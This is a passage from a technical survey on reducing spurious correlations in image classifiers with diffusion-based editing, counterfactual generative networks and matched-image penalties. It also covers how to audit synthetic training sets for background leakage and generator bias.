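$$\begin{aligned}\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing) &+ s_I\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing)\big] \\ &+ s_T\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, c_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_I, \varnothing)\big]\end{aligned}$$

where c_I is the input photograph and c_T the instruction. Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising s_T makes the edit stronger. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with s_I between 1 and 1.5 and s_T between 5 and 10. For the same amount of requested change, their edits stayed closer to the original than those of img2img. They measured closeness with CLIP, however, which may not notice a wrong bill.

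Without a mask, the editor sometimes changes too much or fails to isolate the object. But it can also make other changes that the edit implies. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a lake, the editor added ripples in the water, and when they added a skyline, it added the reflection. A mask drawn tightly around the boats would have prevented the ripples.

### How DDB makes a waterbird on land

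*Diffusion Driven Balancing* (DDB) uses masked repainting to add images to the rare groups. It keeps the background and replaces the object with one from the other class, so the label changes too.

The method first trains an ordinary classifier and selects the images in each class with the lowest loss. Most of these should show the usual pairing, because the background makes them easy to classify. On Waterbirds it selected 1,300 landbirds, of which only 8 were on water. But it also selected nearly every waterbird, including all 56 on land, and turning those 56 into landbirds only adds to the largest group, landbirds on land. The rule did worse on the non-blond faces in CelebA, where 5,125 of the 12,000 selected images showed women. Making them blond produces blond women, who are already common in the dataset.

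Next, textual inversion learns a new word for each class, using prompts such as "A photo of a [C] bird", where [C] is the new word. The 20 to 40 example images come from the rare groups, so the word for waterbirds is learned from images of waterbirds on land. This guards against bad masks. If the mask includes some forest along with the landbird, a word learned from waterbirds on land should lead the model to generate land there again. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, shows an example from CelebA in which the mask covered a blond woman's face as well as her hair. The new face was still a woman's because the word for "non-blond" was learned from pictures of women.

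A program called LangSAM then makes the mask from a text prompt such as "bird". One of its models draws a box around whatever matches the prompt, and a second traces the outline of the object in the box. Stable Diffusion 2 repaints the masked region from a prompt containing the other class's word. After an automatic check discards failed edits, the classifier trains on both the real and edited images.

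On CelebA, the mask covers the hair because hair color determines the label. The generated blond men have short, straight hair, like the men in the original photographs. This is useful because blond hair in CelebA also tends to be long and wavy, and a classifier could rely on length and waviness too.

### How many images the new word needs

On Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues varied the number of images used to learn each word. The automatic check discarded 737 to 1,018 of the roughly 2,400 edits.

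| Images used to learn the word | Edits discarded | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,018 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 818 | 90.5% |
| 20 | 804 | 89.9% |
| 30 | 737 | 93.0% |
| 40 | 782 | 90.3% |

Learning a word seems to help, since every setting beats the first row and loses fewer edits. The peak at 30 example images is less convincing, because accuracy is nearly the same with 20 as with 40 and there is no obvious reason why 30 should be about three points better. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 test images each, three points is about 19 images, a difference that a lucky choice of example images could explain.

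The 93.0% is also the headline result of *DDB*, with a spread of only 0.1 points over three runs. Those runs repeated only the final training of the classifier, not the learning of the word, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger. The four settings with a learned word average 90.9%, which suggests that learning it adds about two points. Yadav and colleagues list the method at 88.4% on Waterbirds, with a spread of 1.8 points.

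### Why hats, bald heads and small dogs defeat the masks

On CelebA, the check discarded 62% of the edits to non-blond people (7,439 of 12,000) and 43% of the edits to blond people. (One table gives the non-blond total as 120,000, but the group counts add up to 12,000.) *DDB* attributes many of the failures among non-blond people to bald heads and hats. A bald head has no hair, so the mask covers something else, and a correct edit would have to add hair where the photograph shows skin. A hat hides most of the hair, so the mask may cover the hat or a strip of hair too thin to repaint convincingly.

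These failures also skew the remaining images. If few of the remaining blond men wear hats, most people with hats in the training set will be non-blond, and a model trained on it could use hats as a sign of non-blond hair.

On MetaShift, the check discarded 299 of the 400 dogs turned into cats, but only 134 of the 400 cats turned into dogs. In many dog photographs, the dog was tiny or not visible, and the mask often covered something else. Even a correct mask covers few positions in Stable Diffusion's latent code when the animal is small. The code has one position for every 8 by 8 block of pixels, so a dog 40 pixels wide is only about five positions across.

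### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie et al., 2024) introduces SCGS (Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis), which starts from the training images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. SCGS groups these images within each class by their features and samples a fifth of them. For each sampled image, it computes a heat map of the regions that led to the wrong prediction, then keeps those regions and repaints the rest with the true label as the prompt. For example, if the classifier mistook a duck in a forest for a landbird because of the trees, SCGS keeps the trees and paints a new waterbird among them.

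This needs no group labels, no segmenter and no name for the spurious attribute, and the label stays the same. But there are few source images, because they come largely from the rare groups. For Waterbirds, Li and colleagues set the number of new images in each class to 40% of the size of the other class, which gives about 1,470 new waterbirds. If the misclassified waterbirds were just the 56 on land, a fifth of them would be 11 photographs, and each would have to be used to make more than 130 new images.

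Li and colleagues also compared masked repainting with plain img2img on the same images. They computed the heat map with Grad-CAM and with a refinement of it, Grad-CAM++. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 68.8% | 45.6% | 62.2% |
| With img2img edits | 73.5% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| With repainting, Grad-CAM mask | 75.5% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
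| With repainting, Grad-CAM++ mask | 77.9% | 69.6% | 75.3% |

Masks helped on all three datasets, but the choice of mask mattered at least as much as having one. With masks from Grad-CAM, repainting beat img2img by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and using the better heat map added another 2.4 to 4.5 points. On CelebA, img2img alone accounted for 19 of the 24 points gained.

### Changing the setting through language

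Dunlap and colleagues' method, ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation), uses a captioning model to describe every training image. GPT-4 then condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that don't mention the class. For Waterbirds, these included a bamboo forest, a lake with mountains behind it, and a car window, which was less useful. Each setting becomes a prompt for editing the training images with either img2img or InstructPix2Pix. A filter then removes bad edits.

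Neither editor was better on every dataset. On Waterbirds, Dunlap and colleagues had to use InstructPix2Pix. On the wildlife-camera images, accuracy was 84.9% with img2img, 76.2% with InstructPix2Pix and 67.5% without edits. InstructPix2Pix often made these images look airbrushed or erased most of their content, perhaps because it was trained mainly on changes of artistic style.

The Waterbirds experiment used 1,139 training images, none from the minority groups. ALIA reached 71.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, about seven points more than the other augmentation methods. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this is still low. ALIA applies the same backgrounds to both classes, so many of its edits place waterbirds on lakes, much like the original training images. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) points out another weakness, that ALIA never revises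 its prompts in response to the edited images or the classifier's errors.

### Changing the object or the context

| Method | Starting image | Keeps | Repaints | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DDB* | Easy images, mostly majority | Background | Object | Changes |
| SCGS | Misclassified images | Region that misled the classifier | Everything else | Stays |
| ALIA | Any training image | Object, if the edit succeeds | Setting | Stays |
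| Yadav and colleagues | Any image with a detected object | Object | Background | Stays |

To make an image of a waterbird on land, one can edit either majority group, repainting the bird in the 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land or the background in the 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water. Repainting the bird offers more source images and keeps the real forest backgrounds, but every new waterbird is synthetic and has to fit the old bird's outline, so a heron cannot easily replace a sparrow. If the edit fails, the image still shows a landbird but is labelled "waterbird".

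Changing the background keeps the real bird in the image, and the label usually stays correct even when the edit fails. Some successful edits will look odd. For example, a swimming duck moved to a forest floor has no visible legs.

Yadav and colleagues use a newer model, FLUX.1-Fill, to make two water and two land versions of each image. Doing this for all 4,795 training images would lower the bias ratio from 0.95 to 0.59 without the need to find the rare groups first. The better balance did not by itself improve worst-group accuracy, which was 89.6% for Group DRO with these images, compared with the 91.6% the paper lists for Group DRO on real images alone. Accuracy rose to 92.5% only with an extra stage of training that taught the network to represent all versions of a bird alike.

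*DDB* keeps the original background, so the same forest appears behind both kinds of bird and gives no clue to the label. This answers Yadav and colleagues' objection that keeping the background may preserve misleading cues. The better part of an image to edit is probably the one that is easier to isolate. In Waterbirds, either the bird or the background can be edited. In portraits, changing hair color affects one region, while changing gender means repainting most of the face.

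Changing the background may not require precise outlines. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector on 287 examples, with labels for coarse image patches instead of single pixels.

### Editing compared with generating whole images

Edited images tend to resemble the dataset more closely than images generated from text alone, so more of them can be added before a classifier's accuracy falls. Dunlap and colleagues added between 200 and 4,000 synthetic images to 4,994 photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy rose with up to 1,000 edited images and then declined. With text-only images, it fell almost immediately, and at 2,000 images it was lower than with real photographs alone. On the wildlife-camera images, text-only generation reached about 76%, nine points less than editing. Some of editing's advantage came from the prompts, which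 Dunlap and colleagues based on pictures of the empty test locations.

Editing did not always perform best. In a notice in their code repository, Dunlap and colleagues report that a software bug had affected their first results. After they fixed it, text-only generation beat ALIA on a dataset of planes, which they then dropped because of problems with the data. Standard distortions also beat ALIA on the bird species.

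Generating whole images produces more diversity than editing real ones, because an edited image keeps the pose and composition of its source. Ghosh and colleagues combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a generator on edited images so that it can produce varied new ones.

Changing only the background carries the lowest risk of a wrong label. If the model replaces the bird, the label's accuracy depends on what the model generates, as it does when the whole image is synthetic.

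Editing usually takes less setup than fine-tuning a generator for each group. ALIA and SCGS use pretrained editors as they are, and DDB learns only one word per class. Masking, repainting and checking took Yazdan Parast and colleagues about one hour for Waterbirds and five for CelebA on a single data-center graphics card, not counting the time to learn the words. Fine-tuning a generator takes hours before it can produce any images, but it can then make any number of them.

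Whole-image generation also needs no mask. For example, a prompt can produce a blond man in a hat, the hardest picture to get by repainting hair.

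## Composing images from separate generators and training on matched images

If every zero in a training set is red, an ordinary generator cannot draw a green zero, because it learns color and shape together. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) use separate generators for the parts of a picture, so that any shape can go with any color or background.

### Independent mechanisms

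The idea comes from causal modeling. A structural causal model describes how each variable S_j arises from its direct causes PA_j and some random noise U_j:

$$S_j := f_j(PA_j, U_j)$$

The principle of independent mechanisms holds that these functions do not influence one another, so replacing one leaves the others unchanged. In a photograph of a gull, one mechanism might determine the bird's outline, another its plumage and a third the background. These features occur together in the data because all three mechanisms depend on the class "gull". Giving the background mechanism a different class breaks the correlation between bird and background without changing the bird.

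A counterfactual generative network (CGN) has three such generators, and each takes a class label and random noise. The shape generator makes a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The texture generator fills a whole picture f with the object's surface, and the background generator makes an empty scene b. A fixed formula joins them:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m)\odot b$$

During training, all three generators get the same label. Afterwards, each can get a different label, which produces images such as a cabbage-textured rabbit in a valley. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet allow a billion combinations.

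### How the losses separate the parts

The formula alone does not force each generator to produce a different part of the image. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the texture generator can produce the entire photograph. This is a risk on ImageNet because each generator starts as a copy of BigGAN, a pretrained GAN that already produces complete pictures. Training uses four kinds of loss to make the copies specialize.

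The reconstruction loss compares the composed picture with one that an unmodified BigGAN draws from the same label and noise. For the shape, the generator's output passes through U2-Net, a network pretrained to outline the most conspicuous object in a picture. The shape loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 and keeps the object between 10% and 90% of the image. (The formula in the paper would instead pull every object towards exactly 10%, so it probably contains a misprint.)

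The texture loss takes 36 small patches from where the mask is strongest and tiles them into a grid. The texture generator has to produce a similar image, which shows the object's surface but not its outline. For the background, U2-Net detects a conspicuous object in the scene, and training minimizes what it detects. The object gradually shrinks and disappears, and the generator fills the gap.

Sauer and Geiger removed these losses one at a time and measured the inception score, which is higher for clear and varied images. The full CGN scored 130, compared with 203 for BigGAN. Without the texture loss the score rose to 198, but the model failed to separate the parts of the image. Its average mask value was 0.9, so the texture generator was drawing nearly everything.

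### Results on colored digits

The first experiments use handwritten digits from MNIST. In the colored version, each digit class has its own color in training. The double-colored version also gives each class its own background color, and the "wildlife" version uses striped and veined textures instead of colors. In the test sets, colors and textures are random. The CGN for digits needs no pretrained parts. Its texture generators end in a layer that shuffles image patches, which prevents them from drawing an outline. The classifier trains on real digits and on composed ones labeled with the class given to the shape generator.

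Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments: Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Both used the generators Sauer and Geiger released, and Ankit and colleagues also trained new ones. The table gives test accuracy; random guessing would give 10%.

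| Training images | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only (Sauer and Geiger) | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real and ordinary GAN (Sauer and Geiger) | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Real and CGN (Sauer and Geiger) | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Real and CGN, released generators (Bagad and colleagues) | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Real and CGN, released generators (Ankit and colleagues) | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
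| Real and CGN, retrained generators (Ankit and colleagues) | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

Ordinary GAN images barely help because they repeat the link between color and digit. The CGN results can be reproduced with the released generators, except for one low score on the wildlife digits. That score rose to 81.4% when Bagad and colleagues left out the real digits, whereas Ankit and colleagues found real digits slightly helpful. Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

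Retraining the generators was less reliable. Bagad and colleagues found that the masks for some digits collapsed into a round blob, and the classifier did worse when more digits collapsed. Penalizing mask pixels near the edge of the image made training more consistent, and classifiers then averaged 89.8% on the colored digits.

The user also has to know that shape determines the label. Sauer and Geiger suggest finding this out by comparing several datasets in which the color matches the digit to different degrees. They trained and tested three classifiers, one on each generator's labels. The shape classifier's accuracy was 85% whether the match was 90%, 95% or 100%. The background-color classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 90% as the match increased, so it depended on the correlation. If the user had only the dataset with a 100% match, background color would have looked like the better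 cue.

### Three output heads on ImageNet

Texture is often useful evidence on ImageNet, so Sauer and Geiger did not want the classifier to discard it. They gave a standard network, ResNet-50, three final layers, called heads. On a composed image, each head learns the label given to one generator. For the rabbit in the valley, the first head learns "rabbit", the second "cabbage" and the third "valley". On real photographs, they average the three outputs and train the average to match the ordinary label. Each batch is half real photographs and half composed images.

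The heads were tested on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shape bias, the share of decisions that follow the shape, was 21% for an ordinary classifier, 55% for the shape head and 17% for the texture head. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

Another test places objects from nine broad classes on new backgrounds. With backgrounds from the object's own class, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. With random backgrounds, it rose from 78.9% to 80.1%. The gap shrank by 4 points, from 7.3 to 3.3, but 2.8 of those points came from lower accuracy when the background was helpful. The classifier relied less on the background without becoming much better at recognizing objects.

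Neither reproduction group had the resources to train on all of ImageNet, so both used a subset of about 35,000 images. The three-headed classifier that Bagad and colleagues trained on it scored 56.8% on ordinary photographs, compared with 75.6% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on the full dataset. It also did worse on three harder test sets, including sketches, where it scored 11.8% against 24.1%. When Ankit and colleagues added composed images, test accuracy fell from 73.1% to 11.4%. The small training set probably explains part of these losses. But the two groups used the same subset and got 57% and 11%, so the details of training must also matter a great deal.

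### What matched images add

Sauer and Geiger train on each composed image as a separate example. But a CGN can also place the same object on several backgrounds, and a training method can use the fact that these pictures match. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group images that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person. They then penalize differences in the classifier's scores within each group:

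$$\hat C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k, \qquad V_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k}\big(s_i - \bar s_k\big)^2$$

Here K is the number of groups, n_k is the number of images in group k, s_i is the score for image i before it is converted to a probability, and s̄_k is the group's average score. V_k is the variance of the scores within the group. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λĈ. An image without a partner forms its own group and adds nothing to the penalty.

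Suppose a classifier gives a gull over the sea a "waterbird" score of 6 (a probability of 99.8%) and the same gull in a forest a score of 2 (88%). Both classifications are correct and the average loss is only 0.06, so ordinary training has little loss left to reduce. But the background shifts the score by 4. With the same shift, a less distinct gull that scored 3 over the sea would score −1 in the forest, and the classifier would misclassify it as a landbird.

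The penalty measures this difference. The average score is 4 and each image is 2 away from it, so the penalty is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. For any two images, the penalty equals a quarter of the squared difference between their scores. CAMEL's consistency losses work in much the same way on probabilities, and here too the classification loss is needed to get the label right.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen show that, for small shifts in features such as the background, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty of this kind. Their version uses the standard deviation of the loss within each group, weighted by the square root of the size of the shift, so choosing λ means choosing how large a shift to guard against. The matched images have to vary in the features that will shift, because a penalty on pairs that differ only in background does not protect against a change in lighting.

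One of their experiments separates the effect of matching from the effect of extra images. The researchers trained classifiers to detect glasses in CelebA portraits, and compressed the portraits with glasses more heavily so that low image quality became a spurious attribute. An ordinary classifier had an error rate of 2% on similar test images and 65% when the link between glasses and quality was reversed. Adding 5,000 copies of training portraits at other compression levels barely changed these rates, because low quality still correlated with glasses. When the penalty linked each copy to its original, the error on the reversed test fell to 13%. Extra samples alone have to weaken the correlation to help, but matched pairs can help without doing so because they show which feature to ignore.

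Exact matching also mattered. When the groups contained different photographs of the same person, error on the reversed test was 28%, probably because pose and lighting also varied within a group. Error on the ordinary test rose from 2% to 13% because image quality had been a useful cue there.

Pairs should also cover both classes. Another experiment trained a classifier to tell men from women on images in which most of the men wore glasses. With 500 matched images divided equally between men and women, the penalty lowered the error on the reversed test from 38.5% to 24.1%. When all the matched images showed men, the penalty lowered the error from 49.4% to 35.7%.

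### Aligning representations across backgrounds

Yadav and colleagues apply the same idea to the network's internal representation. Their images simplify the CGN formula by keeping a real bird and repainting its background, so shape and texture don't have to be learned. However, the background generator receives the bird as input, so the bird and background are not fully independent.

Before any training on labels, their encoder turns each image into a vector z. For two versions u and v of the same bird, the loss is

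$$\ell_{u,v} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_u, z_v)/\tau)}{\sum_{n\neq u}\exp(\text{sim}(z_u, z_n)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant set to 0.2, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions are close together and far from everything else. Without the denominator, the encoder could reach the minimum by giving every image the same vector. The denominator also pushes different gulls apart, however, because this stage ignores class labels.

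After ten epochs of this, Yadav and colleagues train the classifier for two epochs with all groups weighted equally, then switch to Group DRO. They use lower learning rates for the early layers to preserve what the encoder has learned. On Waterbirds, alignment added the 2.9 points of worst-group accuracy reported earlier. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points without the equal-weight epochs and by 6.7 without the lower learning rates, so the training schedule mattered more than the alignment. The paper does not compare alignment with ordinary contrastive training, which would align two crops of the same photograph, so some of the 2.9 points might come from the extra training rather than the changed backgrounds.

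The score without alignment, 89.6%, is also in some doubt. Yadav and colleagues say they labelled each generated background by its prompt, but their table of group sizes counts every version of a photograph under its original background. If Group DRO used the same grouping as the table, half of the generated images were in the wrong group, which could explain why they did not help without alignment.

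The full method barely outperforms last-layer retraining on Waterbirds (92.5% against 92.3%) and on telling foxes from wolves in unfamiliar settings (87.4% against 87.3%). Its advantage is larger on MetaShift, where it reaches 81.7%, against 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 78.3% for the next-best method. The MetaShift test shows cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training, so learning to ignore backgrounds in general may be more useful there than rebalancing the known ones.

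### When an edit changes the true label

A penalty on matched images assumes that everything that differs between them is irrelevant to the label. Suppose an editing model turns a blond woman into a man but also darkens the hair, and the new image keeps the label "blond". The classifier gives the original a score of 6 for "blond" and the edited image −2. Both predictions are right, but the penalty is 8²/4 = 16, four times the penalty for the gull. The classifier can reduce it most easily by ignoring hair color, the one feature the task depends on.

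If the same image were used as an ordinary training example, it would be one mislabeled image among many correctly labeled ones. Its classification loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in the score, whereas the penalty grows with the square of the difference. If one pair in ten were like this and the others were like the gull, the bad pairs would account for 31% of the total penalty. This may partly explain why Goel and colleagues' worst-group accuracy fell to 53.5% when they combined CycleGAN images and standard distortions with a very large consistency weight.

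It is sometimes unclear whether a feature helps define the label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is integral to an elephant or whether a colored elephant is still an elephant. Plumage often distinguishes bird species, so pairing an image of a gull with a version in another bird's colors would teach the classifier to ignore useful evidence.

Ordinary accuracy can drop because of this mistake or because the classifier has stopped using a spurious cue, as happened with image quality, so a drop alone does not identify the mistake. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest raising λ only until the loss on ordinary validation data begins to increase considerably. This limits the damage from bad pairs, but it also limits how much the penalty can reduce the classifier's use of a spurious cue that improves accuracy on that data.

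## Checking for correlations the generator brings from its own training data

Basu and colleagues prompted unmodified Stable Diffusion with "photo of a waterbird on land" and used "water" as a negative prompt. More than half of the sample images in their paper contained water anyway. They did not count all 5,000 images they generated, so the overall rate could differ somewhat.

Suppose the generator puts water behind half of the waterbirds requested on land. With 5,000 images requested per group, that is 2,500 images. Together with the 5,000 waterbirds requested on water, 7,500 of the 10,000 synthetic waterbirds, or three quarters, have water behind them. In general, if a fraction q of a class's rare group gets the common background, that background appears in (1 + q)/2 of the class's images. If the landbirds come out as requested, the synthetic set has a bias ratio of 0.625 instead of the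 intended 0.5. If half of the landbirds requested on water also end up on land, the ratio is 0.75.

That is still far below the 0.95 in the real data, but the group labels are now wrong too. Group DRO would count a duck on a pond as a waterbird on land. Such images are easy to classify, so the group's loss would look lower than it is. Basu and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of each group, but even if all 1,250 discarded images had contained water, a third of the remaining 3,750 would still contain it.

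### Why the usual background comes back

These images are hard to generate for much the same reason that they are rare in photo collections. People mostly photograph ducks on water, and a generator trained on web images learns that pairing. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces a water background. The paper uses the term "contextual contradiction" for cases where the model links one concept in the prompt to something that another concept rules out. Ducks can be on land, but a prompt for a duck on land creates this conflict because the model links ducks to water.

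Attention maps reveal these links by showing which parts of the image each word in the prompt influences. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influences the wolf's mouth and also a moon that the prompt doesn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influence the area around the hand, but "writing" has the stronger influence, and the model draws a pen.

The problem is worse because diffusion models settle the layout and main colors first and the fine detail last, and later steps cannot undo the layout. Huberman and colleagues' guidelines place the scene layout in about the first three of 50 steps. When they requested a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produced a night scene with a moon. A pond behind a duck probably appears just as early.

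Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, observed a different pattern. With an ordinary prompt such as "a brownish octopus", attention to the attribute stayed on the animal throughout, but with an unusual attribute it spread out and faded in the middle and late steps. The two findings may concern different features, since a background is part of the layout and hairy skin is mostly texture.

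A generator that fails to draw an unusual combination can often draw each part separately. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to the rarity of the combination. A model that can draw both dolphins and thorns still tends to draw an ordinary dolphin when asked for a thorny one. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing a common noun with an equivalent description improved unusual images, which suggests that the noun itself triggers some of the associations. For Waterbirds, one could describe a heron's long legs and pointed bill without naming the bird, but the generator might then draw another species, and the label could be wrong.

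### Steering the generator away from the usual pairing

Huberman and colleagues change the prompt during denoising. A language model identifies where the original prompt conflicts with the generator's learned associations and writes up to three prompts for successive stages. For a duck in a forest, the first prompt might describe a chicken in a forest, which the generator can lay out without a pond, and the next would turn the chicken into a duck. Switching too early brings the pond back, while switching too late changes only fine details and may produce a chicken with a duck's plumage.

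They tested this on 100 especially difficult prompts, with GPT-4o scoring how well each image matched on a scale from 20 to 100. The average score rose from 44.3 to 62.1 with the generator FLUX and from 55.7 to 64.4 with Stable Diffusion 3. Unsuitable substitutes caused 63% of the failures they analyzed, and limits of the generator caused another third.

Jiang and colleagues keep the prompt but add a term to the guidance formula:

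$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon(p_{\text{rare}}) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p_{\text{rare}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p_{\text{common}})\big]$$

The first part is the usual guided prediction for the full prompt. The bracket subtracts the prediction for a prompt that omits the unusual attribute from the prediction for the full prompt. The predictions for "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird" both favour water, so the subtraction removes most of that bias and leaves the contribution of "on land". A strength s of 5 worked best on average. At 9, a generated octopus lost its shape, so the method also uses an outline from a reference image to preserve the object.

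Ni and colleagues instead check the unfinished image at every step. They compare it with one reference image of the object and one of the attribute, then strengthen whichever is fading and suppress the other. This worked better than a fixed negative prompt but increased the time per image by about 27%, from 7.4 to 9.3 seconds. If half the images leak, the method is faster than generating more images and discarding the failures only if it raises the usable share above about 64%.

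These experiments measure how well images match their prompts, but none trains a classifier on the images. Each method can also distort the object while correcting its surroundings, and for bird classification that harm would outweigh the benefit. Fine-tuning on real images of the rare group and editing photographs that already have the right background are better tested as ways to make training images.

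### Attributes that nobody requested

A prompt for a blond man doesn't specify age, skin tone or pose, so the generator has to add them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) divides such additions into objects, attributes and relations, and distinguishes them from failures to follow the prompt. Checking whether an image matches its prompt will therefore miss many of these additions.

An attribute the generator adds becomes spurious when it is more common in one class than in another. Suppose 80% of the synthetic blond people and 50% of the non-blond people look young, and the classes are equally large. Then 62% of the young-looking people are blond, compared with 29% of the older-looking people. The classifier can use age to predict hair color even if gender is balanced.

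Fine-tuning can also change these proportions. Basu and colleagues found that some of their clustered DreamBooth models for CelebA specialized in older people, children or athletes. They generated the same number of images from each of a group's 20 clusters, so a cluster containing 1% of the real photographs supplied 5% of the synthetic ones. This adds variety but can also make an attribute more common in one class than it was in the real data.

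The composition of a generator's training data does not reliably predict its output. *RAIGen* cites evidence that a large web dataset has nearly equal numbers of male and female teachers, although generated images of teachers are heavily skewed towards one gender. OpenBias looks for such patterns by using a language model to suggest attributes that might be skewed and a vision model to check how often they appear. It mainly finds attributes that dominate the output.

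*RAIGen* looks for attributes that are nearly absent. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the generator's internal signals into features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature gets the score

$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i)$$

where ν_i is the share of images in which the feature is active and d_i measures how much those images differ from the average, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the feature is rare and distinctive. For doctors, the method found women, framed portraits and medical charts on the wall. When 25 people looked at sets of ten generated images from five professions, they saw the rare attributes in fewer than three images per set on average.

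Adding the rare attributes to the prompts reduced a measure of imbalance from 0.50 to 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though the images matched the original prompt slightly less well. Suppressing the dominant attribute was less effective because the rarer ones did not increase evenly. The method cannot find an attribute that the generator never learned.

### What an unbalanced synthetic set costs

Qraitem and colleagues measured the effect of imbalance directly. They pretrained a smile classifier on synthetic faces, then trained it on real faces from CelebA-HQ. One synthetic set had groups of equal size, and the other copied the imbalance of the real data. The results are again averages over several bias ratios.

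| Synthetic images used for pretraining | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 ± 1.8% | 81.2 ± 0.9% |
| Biased like the real data | 69.6 ± 3.6% | 84.4 ± 1.0% |
| Balanced | 82.3 ± 1.1% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |

Adding balanced images raised worst-group accuracy by 23.4 points, while adding images that copied the imbalance raised it by only 10.7, less than half as much. The biased images may still have helped because extra faces improve the classifier's features regardless of group proportions.

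The leak in the Waterbirds example would probably do less harm, because it gives a bias ratio between 0.625 and 0.75, whereas the biased sets that Qraitem and colleagues tested had ratios of at least 0.9. They did not test the range in between. They also balanced the groups by what they requested from the generator, and they acknowledge that one that follows prompts poorly may not produce a balanced set.

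### Auditing the generated set

An audit can find these problems before any classifier trains on the images. It starts with a list of attributes to check: the known spurious attribute, anything that stands out in a sample of the images, and suggestions from a language model or a tool such as *RAIGen*. A vision-language model then answers a question about each image, such as "Is there water in this picture?", without seeing the prompt that generated it. *RAIGen* puts such questions to two different models to reduce the effect of either model's errors.

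The questions should name the attribute directly. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) describes images in which something mentioned only as a comparison appears inconspicuously in the background, such as a tiger on a team's emblem. None of the evaluation methods tested there detected this. Simple questions are fairly reliable. In *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a vision-language model agreed with people on 94.7% of easy yes-or-no questions about generated images.

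With 400 images per group, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The judge's own mistakes can be corrected with a sample of images that people have labelled. If it detects water in a fraction a of the images that contain it and in a fraction b of those that don't, and it reports water in a fraction r of the whole set, the true fraction is

$$q = \frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

With a = 0.95, b = 0.10 and r = 0.50, the true fraction is 0.47.

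The difference between classes matters most. If the classes are the same size, a classifier that knew only the attribute would reach an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference. In the table below, the first row uses the leak calculated earlier and assumes that landbirds are generated as requested. The other two rows are invented.

| Attribute | Share of waterbirds | Share of landbirds | Accuracy from this attribute alone |
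|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the background | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Bird in flight | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Blurred background | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Flight would predict the class nearly as well as water here, although no prompt mentioned it. Blur is common but does not help predict the class. It may still reduce variety, so the shares should also be compared with those in real photographs.

One remedy is to move each leaked image to the group it shows and generate more images for the group that is short. If half the images leak, getting 5,000 usable images of waterbirds on land takes about 10,000 requests. The new set then needs another audit, because the images that pass may differ in other ways. For example, if the images of ducks on land are mostly close-ups, moving the images with ponds out of that group would make close-ups a sign of a waterbird.

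### How much newer generators have improved

Newer generators handle unusual combinations much better. On RareBench, a set of prompts such as "a horned elephant", Ni and colleagues list scores of 33.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 52.0 for Stable Diffusion XL, 67.3 for FLUX and 75.9 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their method raises the Stable Diffusion 3.5 score to 84.7.

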